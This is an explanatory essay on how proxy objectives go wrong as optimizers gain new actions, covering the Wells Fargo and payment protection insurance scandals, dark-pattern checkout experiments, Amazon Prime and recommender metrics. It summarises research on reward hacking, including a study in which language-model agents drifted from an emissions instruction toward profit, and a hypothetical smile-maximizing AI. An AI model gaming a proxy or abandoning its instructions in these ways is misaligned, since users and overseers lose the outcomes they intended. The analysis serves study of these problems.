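# How proxy objectives drift when recommenders, sales systems and AI assistants are given more actions

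## Proxy objectives, action spaces and the kinds of drift

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system is meant to raise as a stand-in for something people value. The philosopher Sven Neth gives everyday examples in *Against Proxy Optimization*: test scores for education and step counts for health. Proxies are useful because what people value is often hard to measure. When a system that has served people well under a proxy is given new actions, it may start raising the same proxy in ways that serve them badly.

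An online shop might use a program to decide what each customer sees at the checkout, and score it by the share of customers who add something extra to their order. At first the program can only choose which product to suggest. Later a developer also lets it show a pre-ticked box that adds a protection plan to the order, but leaves the scoring formula unchanged. Customers then pay for the plan unless they notice the box and clear it. Real online shops have used such boxes.

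The purchase rate is the program's proxy objective. The program's action space is the set of things it is able and allowed to do. At first this is a list of products, and later it is that list plus the box. A program that writes its own sales text may be allowed to write "only one left" long before it is capable enough to discover that the phrase increases sales. That discovery widens its action space just as a new permission would. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) includes both ability and permission in "optimization power", the range of policies, or rules for choosing actions, that an agent can effectively search. That range depends on the available actions, the model's size, how long it is trained and what it can observe.

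An optimizer is any person, firm or program that picks actions because they score well on an objective, such as a salesman on commission. User welfare is how well off users are. Researchers measure it by asking people how satisfied they are, looking at the choices they make on reflection, or finding out what they would pay. These measures can give different results. For example, a customer who never notices that they bought a protection plan will report being satisfied, even though they would have refused to pay for it.

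For customers, purchases are a proxy of the type that Neth calls correlated. People mostly buy what they expect to like, so a purchase is some sign that the suggestion helped them. For the owner, purchases may not be a proxy at all, since a shop exists to sell things. In that case the box is simply a conflict of interest between shop and customer.

### The shop with invented figures

All the figures in this table are invented. Welfare is the average effect on a customer who sees the page, where showing nothing scores zero.

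| Action | Purchase rate | Effect on welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest product A | 2% | +1 |
| Suggest product B | 4% | +2 |
| Suggest product C | 6% | +3 |
| Show the pre-ticked box | 15% | −4 |

With three products to choose from, the program suggests product C, which is also the best choice for the customer. Welfare is exactly half the purchase rate for all three products, so an analyst who plotted one against the other would see a perfect straight line and might well conclude that the shop had found an excellent metric. When the box is added, the program suggests it instead, because its purchase rate is 15 and product C's is 6. The formula has not changed and the program has made no error, since the box does sell the most, but it is the worst of the four options for customers. The analyst's line would have predicted a welfare of +7.5 for the box.

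If a new set of actions B contains every action in the old set A, the highest proxy score in B is at least as high as the highest in A, because the action that scored highest in A is still available. But the highest-scoring action in B may produce less welfare than the highest-scoring action in A.

A new action affects welfare in this shop only if its sale rate beats 6 percent, and it lowers welfare only if it also brings customers less than +3. If the developer had added a fourth product at 8 percent and +4 instead of the box, welfare would have gone up. A reminder that the customer already owns the item, at 1 percent and +5, would have changed nothing because the program would never have shown it. Even an action worth −10 would do no damage at a sale rate of 5 percent, for the same reason.

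Neth distinguishes the loss against the best available option from the loss against the starting point. The box is 7 points worse than product C and 4 points worse than a checkout with no program. A milder box, worth +1, would be 2 points worse than product C but 1 point better for customers than no program, so two people who disagree about whether it is harmful may only be using different baselines.

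The guarantee about proxy scores also has conditions. The old actions must keep their old effects, and they may not if the shop becomes known for sneaky boxes and customers stop trusting its suggestions. The optimizer must also find the best action. Pan and colleagues trained a program to control the acceleration of some of the cars in a traffic simulation, and rounded its commands to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps gave the program more actions to choose from, but the proxy score stayed roughly level while the score on the true objective fell, so monitoring the proxy alone would not have revealed the decline.

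Whether a proxy is safe depends on the available options, so it makes little sense to call one safe without specifying them. Reward hacking is scoring well on a proxy in ways that defeat its purpose. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the proxy and the true objective rank in opposite order. By that definition, purchases are unhackable over the three products but hackable once the box is added. In later work, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves under stated axioms that the share of an agent's work covered by evaluation shrinks towards zero as the agent gets more tools. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under a fixed proxy, limiting capabilities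 to the right degree both averts catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes.

### More of the same, and new routes to the metric

Suggesting a fourth product and adding a pre-ticked box each give the program one more action, but they produce purchases in different ways. Customers buy a suggested product because they decide it is worth the price, whereas they buy the pre-ticked item because they overlook the box. Purchases were linked to welfare because customers judged what they bought, and the box produces purchases without that judgement. The fourth product therefore adds another action of a known kind, while the box adds a new way to raise the metric.

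The shop could measure this by showing half its customers the same box unticked. If 3 percent of them tick it (another invented figure), then pre-ticking the box accounts for 12 of the 15 percentage points.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the pure case metric manipulation. Someone sets the metric directly without changing anything it should reflect, like a teacher who alters the grades. The box is a little worse because it also charges people for something they did not want.

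Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, make the idea of a route computable. They draw a diagram of causes and effects from the agent's action to its reward, and mark some parts of the world as delicate, meaning that it is hard to write down a reward for them and easy to do harm by manipulating them on purpose. They then train the agent only on the effect its actions have on reward through paths that avoid the delicate parts. One of their examples is a system that recommends content and could do well by making its users' tastes more predictable. In the shop, the delicate part would be the customer's inattention, and the program would earn no credit for those 12 points. The method is demanding because the designer has to get the diagram right and decide in advance what is delicate. The half-and-half test works for a single step, but Farquhar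 and colleagues point out that over longer sequences experiments cannot in general isolate the effect of one path.

The distinction matters most for what a firm can learn from its own records. A firm can use the sales of three products to make a reasonable guess about how a fourth will sell and whether customers will be glad they bought it, but those sales give it no basis for a guess about the box, as the +7.5 shows.

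This distinction is a rougher guide to harm. A button that repeats last month's order bypasses fresh judgement, yet many customers are grateful for it. More of the same, meanwhile, can lead to worse choices. A list of ten thousand products will include some that sell much better than they satisfy, and a program that always picks the top seller will tend to find them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional effect: selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. In their simplest model, where the measure equals the goal plus random noise, the winner disappoints but is still better than an ordinary pick, which would make more of the same fairly harmless. The traffic simulation is a reason not to rely on that conclusion, because the true objective fell even though finer control of a car's acceleration is about as pure a case of more of the same as possible.

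### Goodhart's law

The wider problem is usually called Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart observed in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984, first published in 1975) that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. McIntyre (2000), in a note on the law's origin, quotes an encyclopaedia's explanation of the monetary case, that financial institutions can "easily devise new types of financial assets". On that reading, the law was about new actions from the start. In the shop, the correlation between purchases and welfare across the available actions is exactly 1 before the box and about −0.85 after it.

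Optimizing a proxy hard does not necessarily break its correlation with the goal, and harm does not necessarily follow if the correlation breaks. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies the possible outcomes, which range from the proxy staying informative while the goal rises to its maximum, to pursuit of the proxy driving the goal to its minimum.

### Four things called drift

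Objective drift is a change in an objective, or in the results of pursuing it, after the action space grows. The term covers at least four kinds of change, and a remedy for one may be useless against another.

The shop example shows a shifted optimum. The formula stays the same and the program applies it correctly, but the best-scoring action changes because the list of available actions has changed. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls this "more possibilities, more problems" and gives the example of an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. When it has little power, it gets smiles by doing its job well. With more power, it could stretch people's mouths into smiles with steel fingers, which would score better by its own criterion. More data does not fix a shifted optimum, because the program already has the right numbers, so the shop has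 to remove the box or change what it counts.

If the shop changes what it counts, it has rewritten the metric. After some complaints, it might score the program only on purchases that customers have not cancelled within thirty days, and the box might then score lower than product C. A manager delighted by the 15 percent might equally switch the score to protection plans sold, and make things worse. Neth considers rewriting as a general remedy, where one pursues a proxy while it works and replaces it when it fails. But somebody must notice when welfare starts to fall, and people use proxies because welfare is hard to observe. An outsider can at least trace the decision to rewrite a metric to a person and a date.

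Changed preferences are harder to assess. Suppose that after a year of protection plans, some customers feel uneasy without one and buy it as soon as it is suggested. By their current preferences, they are better off with the plan, but it is unclear whether they are better off than they were before they wanted it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that anyone who wants a system to maximize a user's welfare has to decide what welfare means for a self that changes, and that philosophers have not settled this. The problem is worse if the program made customers uneasy because uneasy customers buy more, since it is then changing their preferences to raise its metric.

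Unfamiliar actions are a problem for systems that learn. The program in the example knew all four purchase rates. A real one would estimate them from past sales, and there are none for the box on the day it appears. The program might guess 1 percent and never show the box, or guess 40 percent and show it to everyone for the wrong reason. Either estimate is wrong by the shop's own measure, an error that a program with a shifted optimum never makes. Trials and more data correct the error, but in this shop that would not help the customers. Once the program has learned that the box sells at 15 percent, it will choose the box on good evidence, and the unfamiliar action will have become a shifted optimum.

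Research on AI agents uses "drift" in yet another sense. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. In the study, four language models from 2024 managed a simulated share portfolio with an instruction such as keeping emissions low, then received emails and news stories that pressed for profit. All four drifted to some degree. Their tools stayed the same throughout, and the study tested whether they still followed the instruction. The shop's program always follows its instruction, so it would pass such a test even with the box on every page.

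## Cross-selling in banks and online checkouts, 1975 to 2025

Employers paid people by measures that missed part of the job long before online shops used software to decide what a customer sees. *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (Kerr, 1975) gives examples from American institutions. Orphanages were meant to place children in good homes, but a director's budget, staff and standing grew with the number of children in the building, so directors had a reason to make adoption difficult. Universities hoped for good teaching but promoted people for their publications.

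Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do so. A bank that wants both sales and trust is arguably in this position. Such a mismatch is therefore little evidence of a problem by itself, and showing that it is harmful requires explaining when such mismatches do damage.

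### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled jobs with several tasks. A banker, for example, can spend the day opening accounts, which the bank can count, or working out what customers need, which it cannot. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that how tired people get depends on their total work, however they divide it among tasks, and that people will do a certain amount without extra pay.

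In this example with invented numbers, the banker is content to work six hours a day and finds each extra hour more burdensome than the last. The total burden of *t* hours is (*t* − 6)²/2. The day's value to the bank is 10 × √(hours on accounts × hours on advice), so either task is worthless without the other.

On a fixed wage, the banker works six hours a day and does not mind how they are split between accounts and advice. The bank asks for three hours of each, and the day is worth 30. The bank then adds a commission of 2 for each hour's worth of accounts. The banker now works eight hours, the point at which the commission no longer makes up for the effort of working longer, and spends them all on accounts, because advice is just as tiring and earns no commission. The bank's count of accounts rises from three hours' worth to eight, while the value of the day falls from 30 to zero.

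The example is extreme because any commission above zero would have had the same effect on advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in this case, if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract that combines a fixed sum with a rate per unit has a rate of zero, even for a worker who does not mind risk.

In the milder case, an extra hour of selling displaces only some advice. If it displaces *k* hours, the bank gains *B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂, where *B*₁ is the value of the extra hour of selling and *B*₂ is the value of an hour of advice. If selling is worth 20 an hour, advice is worth 50, and each hour of selling displaces half an hour of advice, the bank loses 5. It should then pay no commission, even though sales are worth something and it can count them perfectly. If the gain is positive, the best commission rate is still lower when the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

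*k* can also be negative. If teaching basic skills makes the harder ones easier to teach, a school that rewards test scores gets more of both, and tying pay strongly to an incomplete measure is a good idea.

Some evidence on how firms pay their sales staff fits the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite Anderson and Schmittlein's finding that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople rather than independent representatives where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 percent of sales, while managers of company-owned stores typically received no explicit incentive. In the model, franchisees can work under strong incentives because they also own the store's long-term value and so have a reason to protect it.

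*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studied a different distortion, in which a worker has one task but meets different situations, and the measure responds to effort more in some of them than it should. Suppose half of a banker's customers lack a savings account, and an hour spent on them adds one account, worth 2. The other half have everything they need, and an hour spent on them adds two duplicate accounts, worth nothing. If effort *e* costs *e*²/2, the best payment per account is the average of (value × accounts) divided by the average of (accounts squared), which is 1/2.5, or 0.4. If duplicates were impossible to sell, the best payment would be 2. If duplicates did harm of 1 for each hour spent selling them, it would be zero. The best payment for the same count of accounts therefore depends on what else the banker can sell.

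### Which activities to allow

Employers can also restrict what people do instead of changing their pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom model this using the example of private business at work, such as personal phone calls. They assume an employer can ban an activity but cannot limit the time spent on it, since a ban on calls is easier to enforce than a limit of 2 percent of the day.

Suppose an hour of work brings the firm $10, and *t* hours of personal calls are worth 12*t* − 3*t*² dollars to the employee. The employee keeps calling until another minute is worth less than the commission lost. With a commission of $6 an hour, the employee spends an hour on calls. These are worth $9 but lose $10 of work, so the firm should ban them. With a commission of $9 an hour, the employee spends only half an hour on calls. These are worth $5.25 and lose $5 of work, so the firm should allow them. The more strongly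 an employer pays for results, the more freedom it can allow. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly explain the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure and reward.

This result does not carry over directly to cross-selling, because employees earn commission by opening accounts that nobody asked for but not by making personal calls. A higher commission rate therefore discourages personal calls but makes opening unrequested accounts more attractive. Employers that raise the rate need tighter limits on activities of this second kind.

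Holmstrom and Milgrom deal with this case only in passing. They note that if an agent can waste resources on manipulating the measure, the employer should set the incentive to balance that waste against the real work the incentive produces. They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. She could do this because she had access to the answers, and few people would call it a misallocation of effort between teaching tasks.

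### Wells Fargo's sales goals

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, made cross-selling central to its retail division, the Community Bank, from 1998. From at least 2000 until 2016 it published a "cross-sell metric", the average number of products per household. The average was 6.16 at the end of 2013, and the bank used a slogan to promote its goal of eight. It told investors that it sold customers only what they wanted, needed and would use. If that had been true, products per household would have been a fair proxy for how well the bank served its customers.

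A banker in a branch could do little about a national average, so Wells Fargo set daily sales goals. According to the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by its independent directors and a law firm they hired, managers ranked branches and districts against each other, in some regions called several times a day for the latest count, and raised the goals in most years. Headquarters called its sales plans "50/50" plans because it expected only half the regions to meet them. Each January, the bank ran a campaign with higher daily targets. In Los Angeles, district managers in themed costumes formed two lines, and each branch manager ran between them to a whiteboard and wrote down the number of sales.

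Wells Fargo's bankers could earn only small bonuses for sales, but they feared for their jobs if they missed their goals. In early 2012, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250. An average of eleven could bring $500, and thirteen $800. With about 62 working days in a quarter, each extra sale was worth a little over two dollars. Lawyers for the bank's directors read 1,341 records of investigations that ended in dismissal or resignation, in which employees often cited pressure and goals but rarely bonuses. The lawyers did not draw a random sample, and the directors concede that the employees' explanation may have been self-serving, but the size of the bonuses makes it believable.

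Besides offering products, branch employees could open accounts, order cards, set PINs, move money between a customer's accounts and edit the customer's contact details. The Justice Department's 2020 *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true, describes employees using all of these powers without customers' consent. They forged signatures and invented PINs for debit cards that customers had not requested, because an online banking profile earned sales credit and required an active PIN. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts, and the manager's husband had 21.

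The bank noticed early that counting accounts was a poor measure, so in 2002 it also began tracking the share of new accounts into which customers had put more than a trivial sum. This funding rate was useful for a time, because its fall from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012 accurately showed that more and more accounts were unwanted. But the bank also made sales credit depend on funding, and employees responded by transferring money from a customer's existing account into the new one, often for just long enough to qualify. Some employees also undermined customer satisfaction surveys by replacing customers' phone numbers with false ones so that nobody could call them, including at least 192 numbers in one branch.

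Changing the metric failed at Wells Fargo in part because the employees being measured could also create the data for the new one. Even where nobody falsified data, managers treated the minimum as a goal. Arizona's regional head told a subordinate to keep branches above a funding rate of 87.5 percent and warned of the "opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts".

### What the false accounts did to the metric

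Consultants for the directors recalculated products per household, excluding accounts that customers never funded, accounts with suspicious transfers and credit cards that customers may not have authorized. The exclusions changed the result by no more than 0.04 in any quarter. Yet the bank admitted in the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* that unused and unauthorized products had a "substantial effect" in inflating the metric.

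Both can be true, because they concern different products. The bank usually closed unfunded accounts within 90 days, which removed them from the average, but debit cards, the largest category, could stay in it unused for up to four years. Managers working on an alternative measure recognized that as many as ten percent of the products in the metric had gone unused for the past year. Ten percent of 6.16 is about 0.6, or fifteen times the directors' figure. Most of that inflation must have come from products that were not forged but were useless to customers.

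Small changes also mattered because growth was slow. The metric rose by 0.11 in 2013. Of that, 0.04 came from counting a money-transfer product that the bank had previously left out, and the rest came from products that customers had not used for at least a year. The bank presented the result to investors as a record.

Branches, meanwhile, were working towards daily sales rather than the average. A false account counted in full on the day it was opened, even if it closed three months later and had no lasting effect on the figure that investors saw. The next year's goals started from the previous year's sales, including the false ones, so branches needed more false sales just to match the previous year's total. Regional managers complained about this to headquarters.

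### Accounts, fees and penalties

In September 2016, the US consumer finance regulator announced in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million* that the bank's own analysis had found about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that customers may not have authorized. These figures are uncertain because the analysts inferred the lack of consent from patterns in account data. Senator Mike Crapo (2017) reported that a wider review, covering 2009 to 2016, had raised the total from 2.1 to 3.5 million. Wells Fargo said that review's method "errs on the side of customers", so 3.5 million is better read as a high estimate than as a count of forgeries. But the bank later admitted to opening millions of unauthorized or fraudulent accounts and products between 2002 and 2016.

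Most of these accounts cost customers no money directly. According to the CFPB's consent order (2016), roughly 85,000 of the 1,534,280 suspect deposit accounts, or one in eighteen, had incurred fees. These totaled about $2 million, or around $24 per affected account. Customers also faced card fees, damaged credit ratings and misuse of their personal data, and for years the bank hardly looked for such harm.

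Wells Fargo's 2016 penalties totaled $185 million, with $100 million going to the CFPB, $35 million to the banking regulator and $50 million to Los Angeles. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations, including $500 million for investors. According to the US securities regulator, the SEC (2020), the bank had misled these investors about the success of cross-selling. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted a limit on the bank's growth that it had imposed in 2018. It ended the last public order against the bank in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026).

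Wells Fargo's directors blamed the scandal on the sales goals and the pressure to meet them, made worse by a structure that left the Community Bank's leaders largely unsupervised. They concluded that only abolishing the goals, as the bank had done in September 2016, would end it. The directors were judging a company they oversaw, and Bloxham (2017) objected in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that they had largely ignored the board's own central part. The objection is fair about blame, but it does less to weaken the directors' account of the goals, which agrees on the main points with what the bank admitted to prosecutors three years later.

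### Payment protection insurance

British banks caused far greater financial harm, with few forged signatures, by selling payment protection insurance. The insurance was meant to cover loan repayments if a borrower fell ill or lost their job. Lenders sold some 64 million policies alongside loans, often on commission, most of them between 1990 and 2010. Some customers did not realize that the insurance was optional. Others, such as many self-employed people, could never have made a successful claim on their policies.

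The UK's Financial Conduct Authority put refunds and compensation between January 2011 and December 2019 at £38.3 billion. These refunds include premiums and interest, so the two scandals are hard to compare exactly, but the gap is very large. A seller who controls the sales conversation can do a great deal of harm even when the customer has to agree.

In 2011 the Competition Commission, then the UK's competition authority, ordered lenders to stop selling payment protection insurance during the sale of a loan and for seven days afterwards. Lenders could still sell the insurance and pay commission on it, but they could no longer sell it at the moment when customers were least likely to compare policies or refuse.

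### Testing the purchase path

An online shop can test changes to its checkout by showing each of two versions to a random half of customers and keeping whichever sells more. It can test the wording of a button, the order of the pages, the point at which a fee appears and the number of steps it takes to decline an offer. If a confusing page sells more than a clear one, the shop keeps the confusing page, so it can end up misleading customers without anyone deciding to.

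Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured how much more such pages can sell. They surveyed a large sample of American adults about privacy, then told them they would be signed up for an identity theft protection plan, with monthly charges after a free period, unless they declined. Participants did not know the plan was fictitious. A control group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw a mildly deceptive design, in which one button accepted the "recommended" plan and the other led only to "other options". On the next screen, people who wanted to refuse had to state that they did not want to protect their data. A third group saw an aggressive version, which also made people who refused sit through pages about identity theft and then answer a confusingly worded question.

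| Design | Accepted the plan | Increase over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11.3% | – |
| Mild | 25.8% | 14.5 points |
| Aggressive | 41.9% | 30.6 points |

These results provide real figures for the half-and-half test of the pre-ticked box. More than half of those who accepted under the mild design, and nearly three-quarters under the aggressive one, would presumably have refused a plain offer. Tripling the price made no significant difference, which would be surprising if the designs had helped people find something they valued.

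The aggressive design made people angry but the mild one did not, so a shop that watched complaints as well as sales might drop the aggressive design and keep the mild one, believing it had struck a balance. In a further experiment, hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing worked especially well, while urging people to act at once did not. The survey setting limits these findings, because respondents may pay less attention than people spending their own money, and the experiments could not show how many would have cancelled after the first bill.

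In 2015, the ticket resale company StubHub ran an experiment on its American site. Half of users saw prices with fees included from the start, while the other half saw the fees, which came to roughly 15 percent, only at checkout. The group that saw the fees late spent about 21 percent more and was about 14 percent more likely to buy (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2021, *Price Salience and Product Choice*).

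Showing fees later also led users to choose better, more expensive seats, because they saw lower prices while browsing. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28 percent of the difference in revenue to that choice. The effect also appeared among regular users, so experience did not fully protect people from it. The groups differed only in when they learned the full price, and it is hard to see how learning it later would help anyone choose, although everyone saw it before paying and some buyers may have been happy with their better seats.

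After the experiment, StubHub began showing fees late in checkout for all users. Its objective was still revenue, and it did not need to lie about the total. In May 2025, a US federal rule ended this practice by requiring ticket sellers to show the total price whenever they advertise a price.

### Amazon Prime: allegations, a ruling and a settlement

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, the company's paid membership for fast delivery, video and other benefits. It alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their informed consent. According to the complaint, some checkout pages had a prominent button for joining Prime but a hard-to-find link for buying without it, and some buttons did not make clear that pressing them would start a subscription.

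The FTC also alleged that leaving was harder than joining. Cancelling online took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, a process that Amazon employees called "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. The complaint alleged that executives had slowed or rejected simpler designs because these designs reduced the number of subscribers. Amazon denied breaking the law and said its designs were clear.

In September 2025, before the trial, a federal judge found that Amazon had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act by collecting customers' billing details before telling them the terms of Prime. The remaining claims, including those about consent and cancellation, went to a jury. Amazon settled within days, so the jury never decided whether the enrolment pages misled people or whether Iliad was unlawfully difficult.

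Under the settlement, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, which the FTC expected to reach about 35 million customers. It also agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime and to make cancelling as easy as joining. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing. The size of the payment may reflect what it feared from a jury, but it does not prove the allegations.

The parties agreed on automatic refunds for customers who had joined through one of the disputed pages and had used Prime's benefits no more than three times in any twelve-month period. Low use had also been the best sign of unwanted accounts at Wells Fargo. It is an imperfect test because people forget services they chose and use ones they never meant to buy, but Amazon could have run the same test on its own records at any time.

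### Fraud, bad management and the target

One might object that none of this needs a theory of proxies to explain it. Wells Fargo employees forged signatures, and the bank's managers were too stubborn or too frightened to stop them. Most companies have sales targets without opening millions of false accounts.

The bank's leaders also blamed individual employees, and each year they dismissed about one percent of the Community Bank's workforce for breaking the sales rules. If bad employees had been the main cause, these dismissals should have reduced the problem, but quarterly departures over sales misconduct rose from 61 in the second quarter of 2007 to 447 in the last quarter of 2013. Closer scrutiny probably explains part of the increase, and a newspaper exposed the practices in Los Angeles during that last quarter. But the funding rate, which does not depend on how hard investigators look,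 had also been falling for years.

Rising goals best explain this timing. Wells Fargo's investigation gives no sign that branch employees gained important new powers between 2005 and 2012. Misusing the powers they already had became more attractive as honest sales fell further short of the goals. The case mainly shows growing pressure on employees whose action space had always been too wide, so it is not clean evidence about what happens when an action space widens. The improvement after 2013 is harder to interpret, because the bank lowered its goals and tightened its controls at about the same time.

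Wells Fargo employees could open accounts without the customer, which explains the form the harm took. With the same sales goals but without that access, they could have pestered, misled and begged customers, as sellers of payment protection insurance did, but they could not have produced a sale by themselves. The bank later began to email customers automatically soon after an account was opened in their name. These emails would be useful whatever the sales goals were, as long as employees could not change the customer's email address. Employees had previously been able to do so, and millions of customer records contained a Wells Fargo email address, a made-up phone number or the address of a branch or employee.

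Branches across the country worked in the same system, but California and Arizona had the most suspected false funding, both in total and per employee. The goals and the access don't explain why these states were so much worse, or why many employees refused to cheat and accepted a bad review. Regional managers made a difference. One witness described Arizona managers being taught to sell customers several accounts on the same day using "false customer needs", and headquarters sent staff from other regions there to learn from its success. The comparison between regions is imperfect, because some western regions also had to keep up unusually fast growth.

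StubHub got customers to spend more by making a lawful change and measuring its effect honestly, so fraud doesn't explain that case either. Ignorance explains little of what happened at Wells Fargo. In 2004 Carrie Tolstedt, who ran its regional branches and later the whole Community Bank, warned the future chief executive in an email that relying on a single metric would produce "low value, unfunded bad cross sell". She then resisted changing the sales model for more than a decade.

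## Recommenders from item lists to whole sessions, 1992 to 2019

Recommender systems are better evidence than the Wells Fargo case of what happens when an optimizer gains new actions. A recommender system is software that selects or orders items for each user by predicting how that user will respond. The first ones could do little more than score and sort items. By 2019 they could also start a video without a click and send messages to people's phones, and the companies running them had changed their metrics several times.

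New actions explain only part of what went wrong. Some of the risk came from optimizing harder over the same choices. A good deal of the trouble arose because the people who supplied videos and posts learned what the metric favored and made more of it.

### Choosing from a list

The term "collaborative filtering" dates from 1992, when researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto described Tapestry, a mail system whose users could ask for messages that particular colleagues had marked as worth reading. Users had to know whose judgement to trust. Two years later GroupLens, a system for Usenet discussion groups, automated that choice. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5, and the software predicted a reader's score for a new article from the scores of people who had agreed with that reader in the past. The method needs no description of the item, so it suits films and restaurants as well as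 text, as Amazon noted in a patent filing, *Collaborative recommendations using item-to-item similarity mappings* (2000).

Amazon had too many customers to compare each one with all the others while a page loaded. *Amazon.com Recommendations* (Linden, Smith and York, 2003) explains how the company compared items instead. For each item in the catalogue, the software finds the customers who bought it, lists everything else they bought, and calculates how similar each of those other items is to the first. It does this ahead of time.

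One way to measure the similarity of two items is to divide the number of customers who bought both by the square root of (buyers of the first × buyers of the second). Suppose 100 customers bought a tent, 64 bought a sleeping bag and 40 bought both. The similarity is 40/√(100 × 64), or 0.5. If a best-selling novel has 10,000 buyers, 60 of whom also bought the tent, its similarity to the tent is 60/√(100 × 10,000), or 0.06. More tent buyers bought the novel than the sleeping bag, but the novel scores lower because it has far more buyers overall.

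The software stores these results in a table. When a customer visits, it looks up items similar to those the customer has bought or rated and shows the strongest matches. Linden and colleagues point out that the time this takes does not grow with the number of customers or products.

Amazon judged the method by how often people clicked on a suggestion and how often they bought. It did far better on both measures than banner advertisements and lists of top sellers. This was a real gain, though the standard was low. Purchases were a fair proxy here, as they were in the imaginary shop before the pre-ticked box.

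Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, used a different measure. In October 2006 it offered $1 million to the first team that could predict its customers' film ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own software. Contestants received about 100 million ratings, from one star to five, and had to predict others that Netflix kept hidden. Netflix scored them by root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. If three predictions are wrong by 0, 1 and 2 stars, the squares are 0, 1 and 4, the average is 1.67 and the score is 1.29. Squaring makes one error of two stars count as much as four errors of one star.

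Netflix's software had an error of 0.9525 stars, and the team that won in 2009 had an error of 0.8567, an improvement of less than a tenth of a star. Netflix adopted two methods from an earlier stage of the contest but never used the full winning combination, because its engineers judged that the extra accuracy was not worth the work. The error measure was also an imperfect proxy for good suggestions. It counted a mistake about films a customer would hate as heavily as one about films they might love, although customers see only the top of the list.

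But the hidden ratings already existed, so no contestant's program could raise its score by making customers rate films differently. When a company scores its recommender on what users do next, the recommender can raise its score by changing their behavior, even in ways that harm them.

Poor suggestions did limited harm because these systems could only recommend items. A customer could ignore an unsuitable book, and a dull film wasted an evening. But a shop could still favor items with high profit margins, and customers would never learn what it had left out.

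### Clicks and watch time on YouTube

YouTube began building its recommender in 2008, when it ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page that few people used. YouTube later said it moved to suggestions based on each viewer's habits and those of similar viewers. The recommender's proxy objective was clicks, and its action was to choose which videos appeared on the home page and beside the player.

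A click depends heavily on a video's title and thumbnail, both of which the uploader chooses. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan in 2011 who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a video that seems to show the match but finds a person in a bedroom talking about it, then tries the next suggestion and finds the same thing. Each disappointing click counted as a success. In a post on why it had changed its metric, YouTube also mocked the "cleavage thumbnails" that had done well under the old one.

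The recommender had no new powers and still chose from the videos that people uploaded, but its formula influenced what they uploaded and how they labelled it. Unlike the imaginary shop, where a developer added the pre-ticked box, YouTube had thousands of strangers who could add harmful options and had a reason to do so once they understood the metric.

In 2012 YouTube made time watched, rather than clicks, the most important factor in recommending videos. *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* compared choosing by clicks to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of viewers click on a misleading video and leave after 20 seconds, while 5 percent click on an honest one and watch for four minutes. The misleading video gets twice as many clicks, but it produces an average of 2 seconds of viewing each time the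 site shows it, compared with 12 for the honest one.

Views immediately fell by 20 percent, while total viewing time rose. Both figures come from the company, and neither directly measures user welfare. Still, the change of metric very probably helped viewers, because the new metric gave almost no credit for a video that people abandoned in disgust, while the old one gave full credit. The change fixed a known defect without removing any of the recommender's actions. YouTube soon applied the same principle to its search results, as it announced later that year.

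YouTube also had commercial reasons. Its viewers watched more than 4 billion hours a month, but it wanted a larger share of the several hours a day that the average household spent watching television. Longer viewing meant more advertising revenue for YouTube and its uploaders.

Uploaders adapted again, some by shortening their videos so that a larger share of viewers would finish them, and others by lengthening them to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither trick would work reliably, because it was looking for videos that led to longer viewing sessions, including whatever people watched afterwards.

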